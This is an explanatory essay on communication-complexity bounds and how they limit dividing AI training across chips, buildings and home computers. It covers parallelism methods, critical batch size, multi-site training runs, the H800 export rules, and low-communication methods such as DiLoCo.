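Andrew Yao introduced the basic model in 1979. *Communication Complexity and Applications* (Pitassi, 2022) describes it with two players, Alice and Bob. Each holds a string of *n* bits that the other can't see, and together they must answer a question about both strings. They agree on a method beforehand and then exchange bits until they know the answer. A method is measured by the most bits it needs for any pair of strings. No yes-or-no question needs more than *n* + 1 bits, because Alice can send Bob her whole string and he can reply with the answer.

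Some questions can be answered with very little communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of bits and want to know the *parity* of all the bits, meaning whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. Alice sends one bit to tell Bob whether her own count is odd, and Bob replies with the answer. Two bits are enough even for strings a billion bits long. Williams (2020) gives a similar method in *Notes on Communication Complexity* for an election with two polling places. If each has a million votes, one can send its count in 20 bits and the other can announce the winner.

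Now suppose the bits stand for hours in a diary, with a 1 for each hour when the owner is free. Alice and Bob want to know whether they share any free hour. Theorists call this question *set disjointness*, and no short summary of one diary will answer it. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives a short proof. It considers only the 2^*n* pairs of diaries in which Bob is free exactly when Alice is busy, so the answer is always no. If two pairs led to the same exchange of bits, then Alice from one pair and Bob from the other would go through that exchange too, since each player reacts only to their own diary and the bits so far. They would conclude that they share no free hour, which is false for at least one of the two mixed pairs. Every pair therefore needs its own sequence of bits, and 2^*n* different sequences require at least *n* bits.

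Random choices let Alice and Bob answer some questions with far fewer bits. To check with certainty that two copies of a million-bit file are identical, they need to exchange at least a million bits. But Alice can instead treat her file as a number, divide it by a random prime below *n*², and send Bob the prime and the remainder. This takes about 80 bits, and Bob will overlook a difference less than once in 30,000 tries. For disjointness, however, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that the number of bits needed stays proportional to *n* even if Alice and Bob choose at random and may be wrong a third of the time.

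### Cheaper versions of a hard question

The bound for disjointness describes the worst case. If half the hours in each diary are free at random, Alice and Bob almost certainly share one and can answer yes without sending anything. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts Håstad and Wigderson's proof that if each player has only *k* free hours, a randomised method needs a number of bits proportional to *k*, however long the diary is. Checking a suggestion takes even less communication. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) notes that once someone names a shared item, the players can confirm it with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, which is about 20 for a million hours. Confirming that no shared item exists still takes a number of bits proportional to *n*. A unit that happens to find a match can therefore tell the others in very few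 bits, even when a systematic search for one would require many.

Exchanging messages back and forth can also reduce how much data has to be sent. In one of Roughgarden's examples, restated here in terms of friendships, two players both know who is friends with whom in a large group. Alice has a list of people who are all friends with each other, Bob has a list of people who are all strangers to each other, and they want to know whether anyone is on both lists. If only Alice may send a message, it has to be about as long as the membership list. If they take turns, Alice names someone on her list who is friends with fewer than half the group. Everyone else on her list is a friend of that person, so at least half the group drops out. If she has nobody to name, Bob names someone on his list who is friends with at least half the group, and those friends drop out because none of them can be on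 his list. When neither can name anyone, the lists don't overlap. For a million people, this takes about 20 rounds and fewer than a thousand bits. The method needs very little bandwidth, but latency matters more because the players have to wait for a reply in every round.

Even communication that grows in proportion to the input may be small in practice. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second carries in a hundredth of a second. If Alice and Bob each spent a day working out what to write in their diaries, the exchange would add almost nothing to the total time. Disjointness supports the case for dense communication only if the diaries are enormous, or if they change so often that Alice and Bob must keep comparing them.

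### Multiplying matrices on many units

Yao's model doesn't count calculation, so Bob can do all the work once he has Alice's data. Real systems divide work because it is too much for one unit, so a more useful bound has to assume that the units share the arithmetic. Theorists have such bounds for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The product has *n*² entries, and each takes about 2*n* operations, so the full product takes about 2*n*³ operations. Every input number is used in *n* multiplications, so a unit that fetches a number can use it many times if it also holds the numbers to multiply it by.

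Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that this reuse has a limit. A machine with room for *M* numbers in its fast memory must move at least on the order of *n*³/√*M* numbers in and out. *Communication lower bounds for distributed-memory matrix multiplication* (Irony, Toledo and Tiskin, 2004) extended the result to many units with a geometric argument. It treats the *n*³ multiplications as small blocks that fill a large cube, with the two input matrices and the product on three of its faces. The multiplications that one unit performs form a solid inside the cube, and the solid's shadow on each face marks the entries that the unit needs or helps to produce. A solid with a large volume can't have three small shadows, and a cube has the smallest total shadow for its volume. Doubling the side of that cube gives the unit eight times as much work but only four times as many entries to handle, so larger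 shares of work need less data per operation.

Suppose that *P* units share the job evenly and that each has just enough memory for its part of the three matrices. Each unit does about 2*n*³/*P* operations. A preprint of the same paper by Irony and Toledo shows that at least one unit must send or receive on the order of *n*²/√*P* numbers. The ratio of communication to computation for that unit is therefore about √*P*/(2*n*). Doubling *n* halves this ratio, and quadrupling *P* doubles it.

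| Matrix size *n* | Units *P* | Operations per unit | Numbers moved per unit | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 billion | 10 million | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 160 billion | 40 million | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 5 billion | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 million | 1 million | 200 |

The figures for numbers moved are only orders of magnitude, but they are good enough to test whether home computers could share a matrix product. Suppose each computer does 10 trillion operations a second, stores each number in two bytes, and has a 100-megabit connection. One computer finishes the product in the first row in 0.2 seconds. With a hundred computers, the arithmetic takes only two milliseconds, but each computer needs about 1.6 seconds to move its 10 million numbers, so the hundred are eight times slower than one. For communication to take no longer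 than arithmetic, *n* would have to be about eight million. Each computer would then need nearly four terabytes of memory and would spend twelve days on a single matrix multiplication.

More memory reduces traffic up to a point, because units can keep extra copies of the inputs. Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues (2022) proved in *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* that even with unlimited memory, some unit must move at least 3*n*²/*P*^(2/3) − 3*n*²/*P* numbers, and they described a method that achieves this minimum. Ignoring constant factors, a million units with a hundred times the minimum memory could cut their traffic to about a tenth, and adding more memory would not reduce it further.

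In *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds*, Ballard, Demmel and colleagues (2012) calculated the point at which adding units starts to reduce each unit's communication more slowly than its arithmetic. If the matrices fill the memory of 100 units, the best methods reduce both in the same proportion up to roughly 1,000 units. Beyond that, using eight times as many units cuts each one's arithmetic to an eighth but its communication only to a quarter. Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations, communicates less but reaches this limit with fewer units.

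These bounds assume the system starts with a single copy of the input matrices. A company that runs a million copies of a model gives each copy its own full set of parameters, and if each copy fits on one unit, its multiplications need no data from other units. The bounds therefore limit how finely engineers can divide one large multiplication, but not how many separate ones can run at once.

This kind of bound also applies to computations other than neural networks. According to Ballard and colleagues, it covers finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. In *Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed-Memory Computations*, Scquizzato and Silvestri prove bounds for sorting and for stencil computations, the family that includes Rule 110.

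### Bisection bandwidth and the shape of the network

Al Daas and colleagues assume that every pair of units has its own link, so messages never queue behind one another. In most real networks, messages between different units share links, and a network can have plenty of capacity in total but too little in one place. *Bisection bandwidth* measures this weakness. It is the smallest total link capacity between two halves of the network, across all the ways of dividing the units equally.

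Yao's model applies if Alice stands for one half of the network and Bob for the other. If solving their problem requires them to exchange a certain number of bits, the network can't finish until those bits have crossed between the halves. For matrix multiplication from a single copy of the inputs, Irony, Toledo and Tiskin proved that on the order of *n*² numbers must cross between the halves, wherever the network is split in two. With *n* = 10,000 and two bytes per number, that is about 200 megabytes. If a single 100-megabit-per-second link joins the halves, the transfer takes about 16 seconds, however fast the units on either side are.

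Linking every pair of *P* units gives the most capacity across the cut, but it takes *P*(*P* − 1)/2 links. A thousand units need 499,500 links, and a million need almost 500 billion. A tree, in which each unit has a link to one unit above it and to a few below, connects all the units with *P* − 1 links.

| Arrangement of 1,000 units | Links | Links between the two halves | Most links a message must cross |
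|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 499,500 | 250,000 | 1 |
| Ring | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Tree with two branches below each unit | 999 | 1 (halves nearly equal) | 18 |

The tree saves links by giving up capacity near the top. If 500 units on one side all send messages to the other, the messages must take turns on one link, and if that link breaks, the system splits in two. A tree still works very well for questions like parity, because each unit combines the results from below with its own and passes only one bit up. It works very poorly for the librarians who regroup their books by subject, because about half of the books have to pass through the top.

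In 1985, Charles Leiserson of MIT proposed the *fat tree*, in which links nearer the top have more capacity. This relieves the bottleneck, but the upper links need the combined capacity of many lower ones. Engineers can provide that within a data centre, but it is much harder between home computers because their owners' connections limit how much each can send.

### From the bounds to advanced reasoning

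A superintelligence could not beat these bounds by being clever, because they hold even if Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. It could, however, avoid the problems they apply to, perhaps by storing related information on the same unit, keeping copies of whatever it often needs, or accepting an approximate answer. If a tenth of all hours suit both Alice and Bob, they can compare a hundred randomly chosen hours and will almost certainly find one that works, using about 2,000 bits. They need much more communication when a million hours contain a single match, or none.

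How much data has to move depends on the size of the units as much as on the task. In the last row of the table of matrix products, 10,000 chips move about 10 billion numbers between them. If the same chips are spread across 100 buildings and each building counts as one unit, about a billion numbers have to travel between buildings, and the rest of the traffic stays inside them. A theorem that a task needs heavy communication between chips may therefore be a poor guide to how much data must move between cities.

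For a single matrix multiplication, the evidence clearly favours dense communication unless the matrices are enormous. Spreading each multiplication of a neural network over home computers is therefore a poor idea, although engineers can also split a network in other places, such as between its layers. No one has proved whether reasoning as a whole resembles parity, disjointness or a matrix product. Some of it probably resembles parity, since a laboratory can often summarise what its colleagues need to know from a year's work in ten pages. Other work may be more like disjointness. Suppose two units each hold a million half-formed ideas, and a discovery depends on finding the one idea in each collection that fits with one in the other. Unless something narrows the search, the units will have to exchange a large part of what they hold, and do so again as their ideas change.

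The history of human research can't show how common it is for work to need fast communication between its parts. People exchange ideas only as fast as they can talk, write and read, so the projects they have managed to divide are mostly ones that tolerate slow communication. Some valuable work may need much faster exchange, and human institutions would have had little chance to discover it.

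## Training one model with synchronisation at every step

Engineers can measure communication in training unusually well because training repeats the same calculation many times and they can count every byte the units exchange. In the standard method, all the units synchronise after every step. Developers already run this method across separate buildings, although it seems to need dense communication, and NVIDIA, the chip maker, has tested it between two cities about 1,000 km apart.

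### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large amount of text. In each training step, it processes a *batch* of text, often millions of tokens long. The *forward pass* runs the batch through the model's layers to produce predictions. The *backward pass* goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter that shows how changing that parameter would change the error. The software then uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly.

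Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step adjusted, so the steps have to happen in order, and a very large run may need more than a million of them. The work inside a step is much easier to divide. Engineers have four main ways to divide it and usually combine several.

### Four ways to divide a step

In *data parallelism*, each unit has a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each unit calculates a gradient from its share. The units then average their gradients and each makes the same adjustment to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

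*Tensor parallelism* divides the matrix multiplications within each layer. Each unit computes only part of a layer's result, so the units have to combine these parts before they can continue. They do this several times in every layer, and the bounds on matrix multiplication explain why the traffic is heavy.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each unit a group of consecutive layers. Each unit sends the next one its *activations*, the numbers that represent each token at that point in the model, and gradients return through the units in reverse order during the backward pass. Engineers split the batch into *microbatches* so that the units can work at the same time, but some units are still idle at the beginning and end of each step.

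*Expert parallelism* applies to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts are on different units, so a token's activations travel to the chosen experts and back in each of these layers.

A rough example shows how much data each method moves. The example model has 100 billion parameters in 100 layers, represents each token by 10,000 numbers between layers, and stores each number in two bytes. One copy of the model processes 100,000 tokens per step. For expert parallelism, the example instead uses a model of the same width with eight experts per token in every layer.

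| Method | What the units send | How often | Data per step in the example | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results, pooled by all units | About four times per layer, for every microbatch | 800 GB pooled by each unit | Fastest, usually inside a server or rack |
| Expert | Activations and their gradients, between any two units | Four times per layer, for every microbatch | 6,400 GB, shared among all the units | Fast, inside one cluster |
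| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients, between neighbours | Twice per boundary, for every microbatch | 4 GB at each boundary | Moderate, sometimes between buildings |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 200 GB per copy | Slowest, between buildings or cities |

Data parallelism moves 50 times as much data in this example as a pipeline boundary does, but distance usually slows it less. The gradients for the last layers are ready first, so the units can send them while they calculate the rest. A pipeline station can't start on a microbatch until its activations arrive. Distance slows tensor parallelism the most, because its 400 exchanges would add four seconds to every microbatch if each message took ten milliseconds.

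Meta followed this ranking when it trained its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026, *ScaleAcross Explorer*). Tensor and expert parallelism stayed within one zone of a building, pipelines ran between zones, and data parallelism ran between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

The order of the last two methods, data parallelism and pipeline parallelism, can change with the model. Li, Golden and colleagues tested both on clusters joined by links with a sixteenth of the capacity needed for every chip to send at full speed. Data parallelism between the clusters was 28% faster for a model with 17 billion parameters and no experts, but pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a model with 128 experts per layer. Adding experts adds parameters, and therefore more gradients for data parallelism to send, while the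 activations sent in pipeline parallelism stay the same size.

### Adding up gradients in a ring

The *all-reduce* operation gives every unit the sum of all the gradients. Connecting the units in a ring spreads the traffic evenly, whereas if every unit sent its gradient to one central unit, that unit's link would become a bottleneck.

Suppose four shops in a ring each have sales figures for the same four products, and every shop wants the totals. Each shop sends its figure for a different product to the shop on its right, which adds its own figure and passes on the sum. After three rounds, each shop has the total for one product. Three more rounds carry the totals to everyone. Each shop has then sent six numbers, one and a half times the length of its list. When *M* units sum their gradients this way, each sends 2(*M* − 1)/*M* times the length of the gradient, which is always less than twice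 its length. A unit therefore sends almost the same amount of data in a ring of a thousand as in a ring of a hundred.

But the number of rounds grows with the size of the ring, and each round must wait for a message. When Li, Golden and colleagues simulated data parallelism with 1,024 chips per group, training slowed sharply once the latency between buildings reached a millisecond. Each round carried so little data that the chips spent most of their communication time waiting.

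NVIDIA reduces this problem with a hierarchical version. Chips first add up their gradients within each site, then the sites exchange the sums, and each site distributes the result to its own chips. This works because the sum of a thousand gradients takes no more data to send than one gradient, so averaging gradients is more like finding the parity of Alice's and Bob's bits than like comparing their diaries.

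### The critical batch size

Data parallelism divides each batch among the units, so the largest useful batch limits how many units developers can add and how rarely they can synchronise. Enlarging the batch eventually stops helping because the gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model, and each increase in size improves that estimate less. Opinion polls have the same limit. Polling 1,000 voters gives a far better estimate than polling ten, but polling ten million is hardly better than polling one million.

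Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula for this trade-off that goes back to earlier work by McCandlish and colleagues. Let *B* be the batch size, *D* the fewest tokens that can bring a model to a given quality, and *S* the fewest steps that can do so. Then:

tokens needed = *D* × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

steps needed = *S* × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

*B*crit is the *critical batch size*. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps.

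| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

Going from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes five and a half times as much data and computation. This kind of training needs at least *S* steps in sequence, however much hardware it uses and however good the links are.

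Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and didn't depend on model size. A run with 100 times as much data could therefore use batches about ten times as large, but would also need about ten times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same relationship in 2024 with a different set-up, which makes the result more credible.

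The limit also depends on the stage and kind of training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the critical batch size starts small, grows quickly and then levels off. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches work better when a model sees the same text many times, probably because the noise in small batches discourages memorisation. Even under a deadline, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could do better with a small batch on fewer chips than with a large batch on more. If developers run short of good text and have to reuse it, they may gain less from adding units. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches also save steps only up to a point in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

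### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) uses these ideas to design a training run far larger than any at the time. It would draw ten gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Epoch AI therefore spreads it over 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, each near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and take 100 days to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

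Each site holds a full copy of the model, and the sites use only data parallelism between them. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites must process each batch in about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants synchronisation to add no more than 5% to that time, which is about a quarter of a second.

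Synchronising takes about 220 milliseconds, or less if the sites begin sending before they finish calculating. Light in fibre takes five microseconds per kilometre, so a signal travels the 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. The gradient has 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and sending it over links of 6 petabits per second in each direction takes about 190 milliseconds.

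Links of this size would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but they would be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. That $410 million is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the chips would cost about $150 billion more.

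The denser exchanges, including tensor and pipeline parallelism, all stay inside the sites. Epoch AI openly makes the large assumption that coordinating them there is a solved problem. Even the smallest site would have about 110,000 chips, so the design shows that a training run doesn't have to be in one place, but it gives no reason to think that small, scattered computers could do the same job. With an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second, one synchronisation would take about 32 hours, and the whole run more than 6,000 years.

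The batch size is the least certain number in the calculation, because Bergsma and colleagues worked with training runs thousands of times smaller. If the critical batch size were a tenth of the estimate, each batch would take less than half a second to process, and a synchronisation of 220 milliseconds would lengthen the step by almost half. More bandwidth could remove most of that delay. Distance would have little effect on a step of 4.8 seconds. Even a ring of fibre around the Earth would have a latency of only about 200 milliseconds, which together with the time to send the gradient would add about 8%.

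A much larger model wouldn't necessarily make communication a bigger bottleneck. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and each parameter adds one number to the gradient. If every parameter is active for every token, doubling the size of the model doubles both the arithmetic and the data to send, so the ratio stays the same. The bandwidth a site needs depends on how many tokens it processes between synchronisations and how fast its chips are. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way because they have to synchronise parameters that most tokens never use. Epoch AI's design has 18 parameters to synchronise for every active one.

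### Training runs in more than one building

According to its report *Gemini* (2023), Google had already divided training this way for its largest model of that year, using several data centres. Each group of tightly connected chips split a copy of the model among its chips, and the groups used data parallelism with one another. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several groups of 8,960 chips. Google doesn't say how far apart the groups were, but Epoch AI suspects they were in two to four neighbouring buildings.

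Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that Gemini 2.5 made useful progress during 93% of its training time, compared with 97% for the smaller run in 2023. The rest of the time was lost to failures and recovery, so the difference may have more to do with the number of chips than with distance. They also report that since 2017 the peak arithmetic of each of Google's tightly connected groups has grown about 3,600 times, partly through the use of less precise numbers, while bisection bandwidth has grown only about 39 times. Google therefore trains with much less communication per operation than it once did, though each group still depends on very fast links. The newest group has a bisection bandwidth of 77 terabytes per second. A single link in Epoch AI's ring would carry almost ten times that, so it would be a dense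 connection over a long distance.

NVIDIA's long-distance test is the most direct evidence because it compares training the same model on one site and on two. The company trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. A message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites. Training on two sites ran at over 96% of the speed of training on one. NVIDIA sells the equipment, and 3,072 chips is a small number for a leading model, but the result fits Epoch AI's calculation.

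According to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *multicluster training*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, has built sites specifically for such runs. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it chose distant sites because they offered land and power. It describes the network as supporting a single training job, in which one slow part can leave all the other chips idle.

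Microsoft designed each site to keep chips close together. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the buildings have two storeys to shorten the cables, and calls the speed of light a key bottleneck. Links between chips in the same rack carry 1.8 terabytes per second, about 18 times as much as links between racks. Neither announcement gives the speed of a training run that used both sites, so they are better evidence of what Microsoft expects to do than of how well training across sites works.

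Meta expects its runs to spread further as well. Li, Golden and colleagues say that limits on power are pushing Meta towards regions that may be more than 200 km apart, and they have tested communication through spools of fibre up to 500 km long. In Meta's data centres, links between regions lose data packets more than 20 times as often as links within a building. Epoch AI's estimate of synchronisation time mostly leaves out the effect of these losses.

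### The H800 as a natural experiment

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that passed both a threshold for arithmetic and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It could do the arithmetic used in AI training nearly as fast as the H100, the company's leading chip, but its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The rule created something close to the experiment described earlier, in which researchers slow the links and leave the units alone.

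The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because that method depends most on the link speed that the H800 had lost. It combined data parallelism with a 16-stage pipeline, spread the experts over eight servers, and sent each token to experts on at most four of them. Sending data to and from the experts still took about as long as the calculation, so DeepSeek scheduled the two to run at the same time and set aside 20 of the 132 processing cores on each chip for communication.

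V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out, and its main training took only about 2.8 million chip-hours. Developers can evidently work around a loss of more than half the bandwidth within a server, though this takes a lot of engineering and some of each chip's capacity. But nobody trained the same model on H100s, and DeepSeek also saved computation in other ways, such as by using less precise numbers. Its servers also had fast links to one another, with about 400 gigabits per second for each chip, which is 4,000 times as fast as a 100-megabit home connection. V3 is therefore good evidence about training over moderately slower links, but not about training over very slow ones.

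The US government abandoned the bandwidth threshold before V3 existed. Chips like the H800 complied with it but could still train advanced models, so in October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced it with limits on total arithmetic performance and on arithmetic performance per unit of chip area, which ruled out the H800. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had full-speed links but much lower arithmetic performance. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, though in July it said it would grant them. Regulators thus still regard communication as important, but no longer rely on limiting it alone.

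### Whether developers still need giant clusters

In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), Lockwood questions whether the largest clusters are worth building, arguing that better methods have become more important than bigger models. His main example is a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. It cost 15 times as much per token as the company's standard model, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by July. OpenAI's first reasoning model was a great success, and Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster. Data from a couple of dozen commercial training runs also suggested to him that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days on medium-sized clusters. He attributes the giant sites still opening mostly to sunk costs, because companies planned them years ago.

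Lockwood helped design such clusters at Microsoft and now works for VAST, which sells data storage. He describes the talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion. The inference about the reasoning model is indirect, and one disappointing model is weak evidence that scaling has stopped helping. He also grants that large clusters save time, since 100,000 chips can do in three days what 10,000 do in a month. According to the formula for batch size, however, this holds only while the batch stays well below its critical size.

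Epoch AI assumes that demand for very large runs will continue, and expects companies to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get the power. Separate sites add points of failure, complicate the engineering, and need permits from several authorities, but utilities are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one enormous one. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to spread out once they need more than about ten gigawatts, with individual sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

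The two disagree about how much computing power developers will want for one training run, but both think training doesn't need a single giant site. Neither gives much support to training on loosely connected home computers, because even a medium-sized cluster has thousands of chips joined by fast links. Epoch AI also notes that a single campus can use any training method that works across distant sites, and might be the only place to use a future method that needs more communication. This matters especially for systems far beyond today's. A company that doesn't know how a superintelligence will learn has some reason to keep its chips together.

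## Training one model with rare synchronisation

Synchronising after every step is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary data parallelism would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 if each participant could upload 60 megabits per second, a typical consumer speed. Exchanging a 32-bit number for each of the 671 billion parameters would take about eight days per step. The run needs about 235,000 steps, so it would last about 5,000 years.

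Researchers can now train models with hundreds of times less communication than this, though the resulting models are often slightly worse. How much worse depends mainly on how many copies train at once and how long each trains between synchronisations.

### DiLoCo step by step

The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It adapts federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on people's devices.

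All the copies start a round with the same parameters. Each copy then takes *H* ordinary training steps, called *inner steps*, on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. At the end it works out how far its parameters have moved:

change in copy *m* = old parameters − parameters of copy *m* after *H* steps

The copies send one another these changes and average them. The average over *M* copies is the *outer gradient*:

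outer gradient = (change in copy 1 + … + change in copy *M*) / *M*

Each copy then goes back to the old parameters and adjusts them with an *outer optimiser*, a rule that turns the outer gradient into an update. DiLoCo uses a rule called Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running record of earlier rounds:

momentum = *μ* × previous momentum + outer gradient

new parameters = old parameters − *η* × (outer gradient + *μ* × momentum)

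The usual settings are *μ* = 0.9 and *η* = 0.7. Suppose a parameter starts the first round at 10, and two copies move it to 9.0 and 9.4. The changes are 1.0 and 0.6, so the outer gradient is their average, 0.8. The momentum is also 0.8, because there are no earlier rounds. The new value is 10 − 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 8.94, whereas plain averaging would have given 9.2. Momentum moves a parameter further when successive rounds push it in the same direction, and less when they push it in opposite directions. Douillard and colleagues found that it gave much better models than plain averaging.

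The copies exchange as much data per synchronisation as in data parallelism, but they synchronise only once every *H* steps. Douillard and colleagues reported only a small loss in quality with *H* as high as 500. Synchronising that rarely would cut the communication time in Epoch AI's example from 5,000 years to about 11.

### Smaller messages, spread over time

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the copies still exchange all their parameters at once while the chips sit idle. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronises them in turn. With 24 fragments and 24 inner steps, for example, the copies exchange one fragment after every step, so they need a steady link with about a twenty-fourth of the peak capacity. The copies also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later.

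*Quantisation* shrinks the messages by rounding each number to fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes them four times smaller, and going to 4 makes them eight times smaller. *Sparsification* sends only some of the numbers, often the largest, and saves the rest for later. Both methods can use *error feedback*, in which each copy stores the difference between what it calculated and what it sent, and adds this to its next message.

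If these savings simply multiplied, they would change Epoch AI's example as follows.

| Methods used | Extra saving | Time spent on communication |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with 32-bit numbers | – | About 5,000 years |
| DiLoCo with 500 inner steps | 500 times | About 11 years |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 8 times | About 16 months |
| The same, sending a quarter of the numbers | 4 times | About 4 months |

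The last row is optimistic because it ignores the data needed to identify which numbers a copy has sent, and because nobody has shown that this combination works on a model of that size. Each participant would also need more than a terabyte of memory to store the parameters, which no ordinary home computer has.

Rounding works well only up to a point. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, tested it on a model with 2 billion parameters. Cutting the outer gradients from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, by only 0.09%. Cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%. More elaborate compression may do better, but rounding alone seems unable to go much below 4 bits without a large rise in loss.

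Another approach, *low-rank* approximation, approximates a large table of numbers by the product of much narrower ones. *Lordo* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) combines this with rare synchronisation. If all the copies share one compressed form, the model can learn only in the few directions that this form can represent, and each new form inherits the same limit. *Lordo* therefore adds part of the uncompressed gradient to each copy's own steps. For models with 125 million and 720 million parameters, this needed about a tenth of the communication of data parallelism with the same kind of compression. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was less than 1% worse.

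### The price in quality

Copies that train separately diverge, and the average of their changes differs slightly from what they would have learned together. The Google team found that the changes from different copies point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging such changes divides their length by roughly the square root of the number of copies, so the average of 16 is only about a quarter as long as each one.

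How much extra compute this takes is uncertain. Epoch AI bases its estimate on a DiLoCo study by Charles and colleagues (2025), and reads the results as showing that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same quality. It extrapolates this to about six times as much at 10,000 copies, which matches an increase of about 14% each time the number of copies doubles. Going from one copy to eight is only three doublings, while reaching 10,000 takes more than 13, so the estimate extends far beyond the result it is based on.

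In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 copies and proposed IsoLoCo, a variant that borrows from methods for merging separately trained models. A matrix of parameter changes can be broken down into independent patterns, some much stronger than others. IsoLoCo gives them all the same strength before the outer update, which helps mainly by stopping a few strong patterns from dominating. The table below shows how much higher the loss was than with data parallelism, using the same total compute and 30 inner steps.

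| Copies | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% lower |
| 64 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 128 | 16.5% | 9.7% | – | – |

These percentages look small because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The larger model took about eight times as much compute to train as the smaller one, yet its loss under data parallelism was only 8.6% lower. With DiLoCo on 64 copies, the larger model did barely better than the smaller one did with data parallelism, so nearly all the extra compute was wasted.

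Interpolating between the two model sizes suggests that training the larger model with DiLoCo takes roughly 1.4 times the compute at eight copies, close to Epoch AI's figure, and roughly seven times at 64 copies. The rule behind Epoch AI's extrapolation gives a little over two times at 64 copies, which is about what IsoLoCo takes. Epoch AI's estimate for 10,000 copies may therefore be much too low for DiLoCo, though a better way of combining the copies' changes could make up much of the difference.

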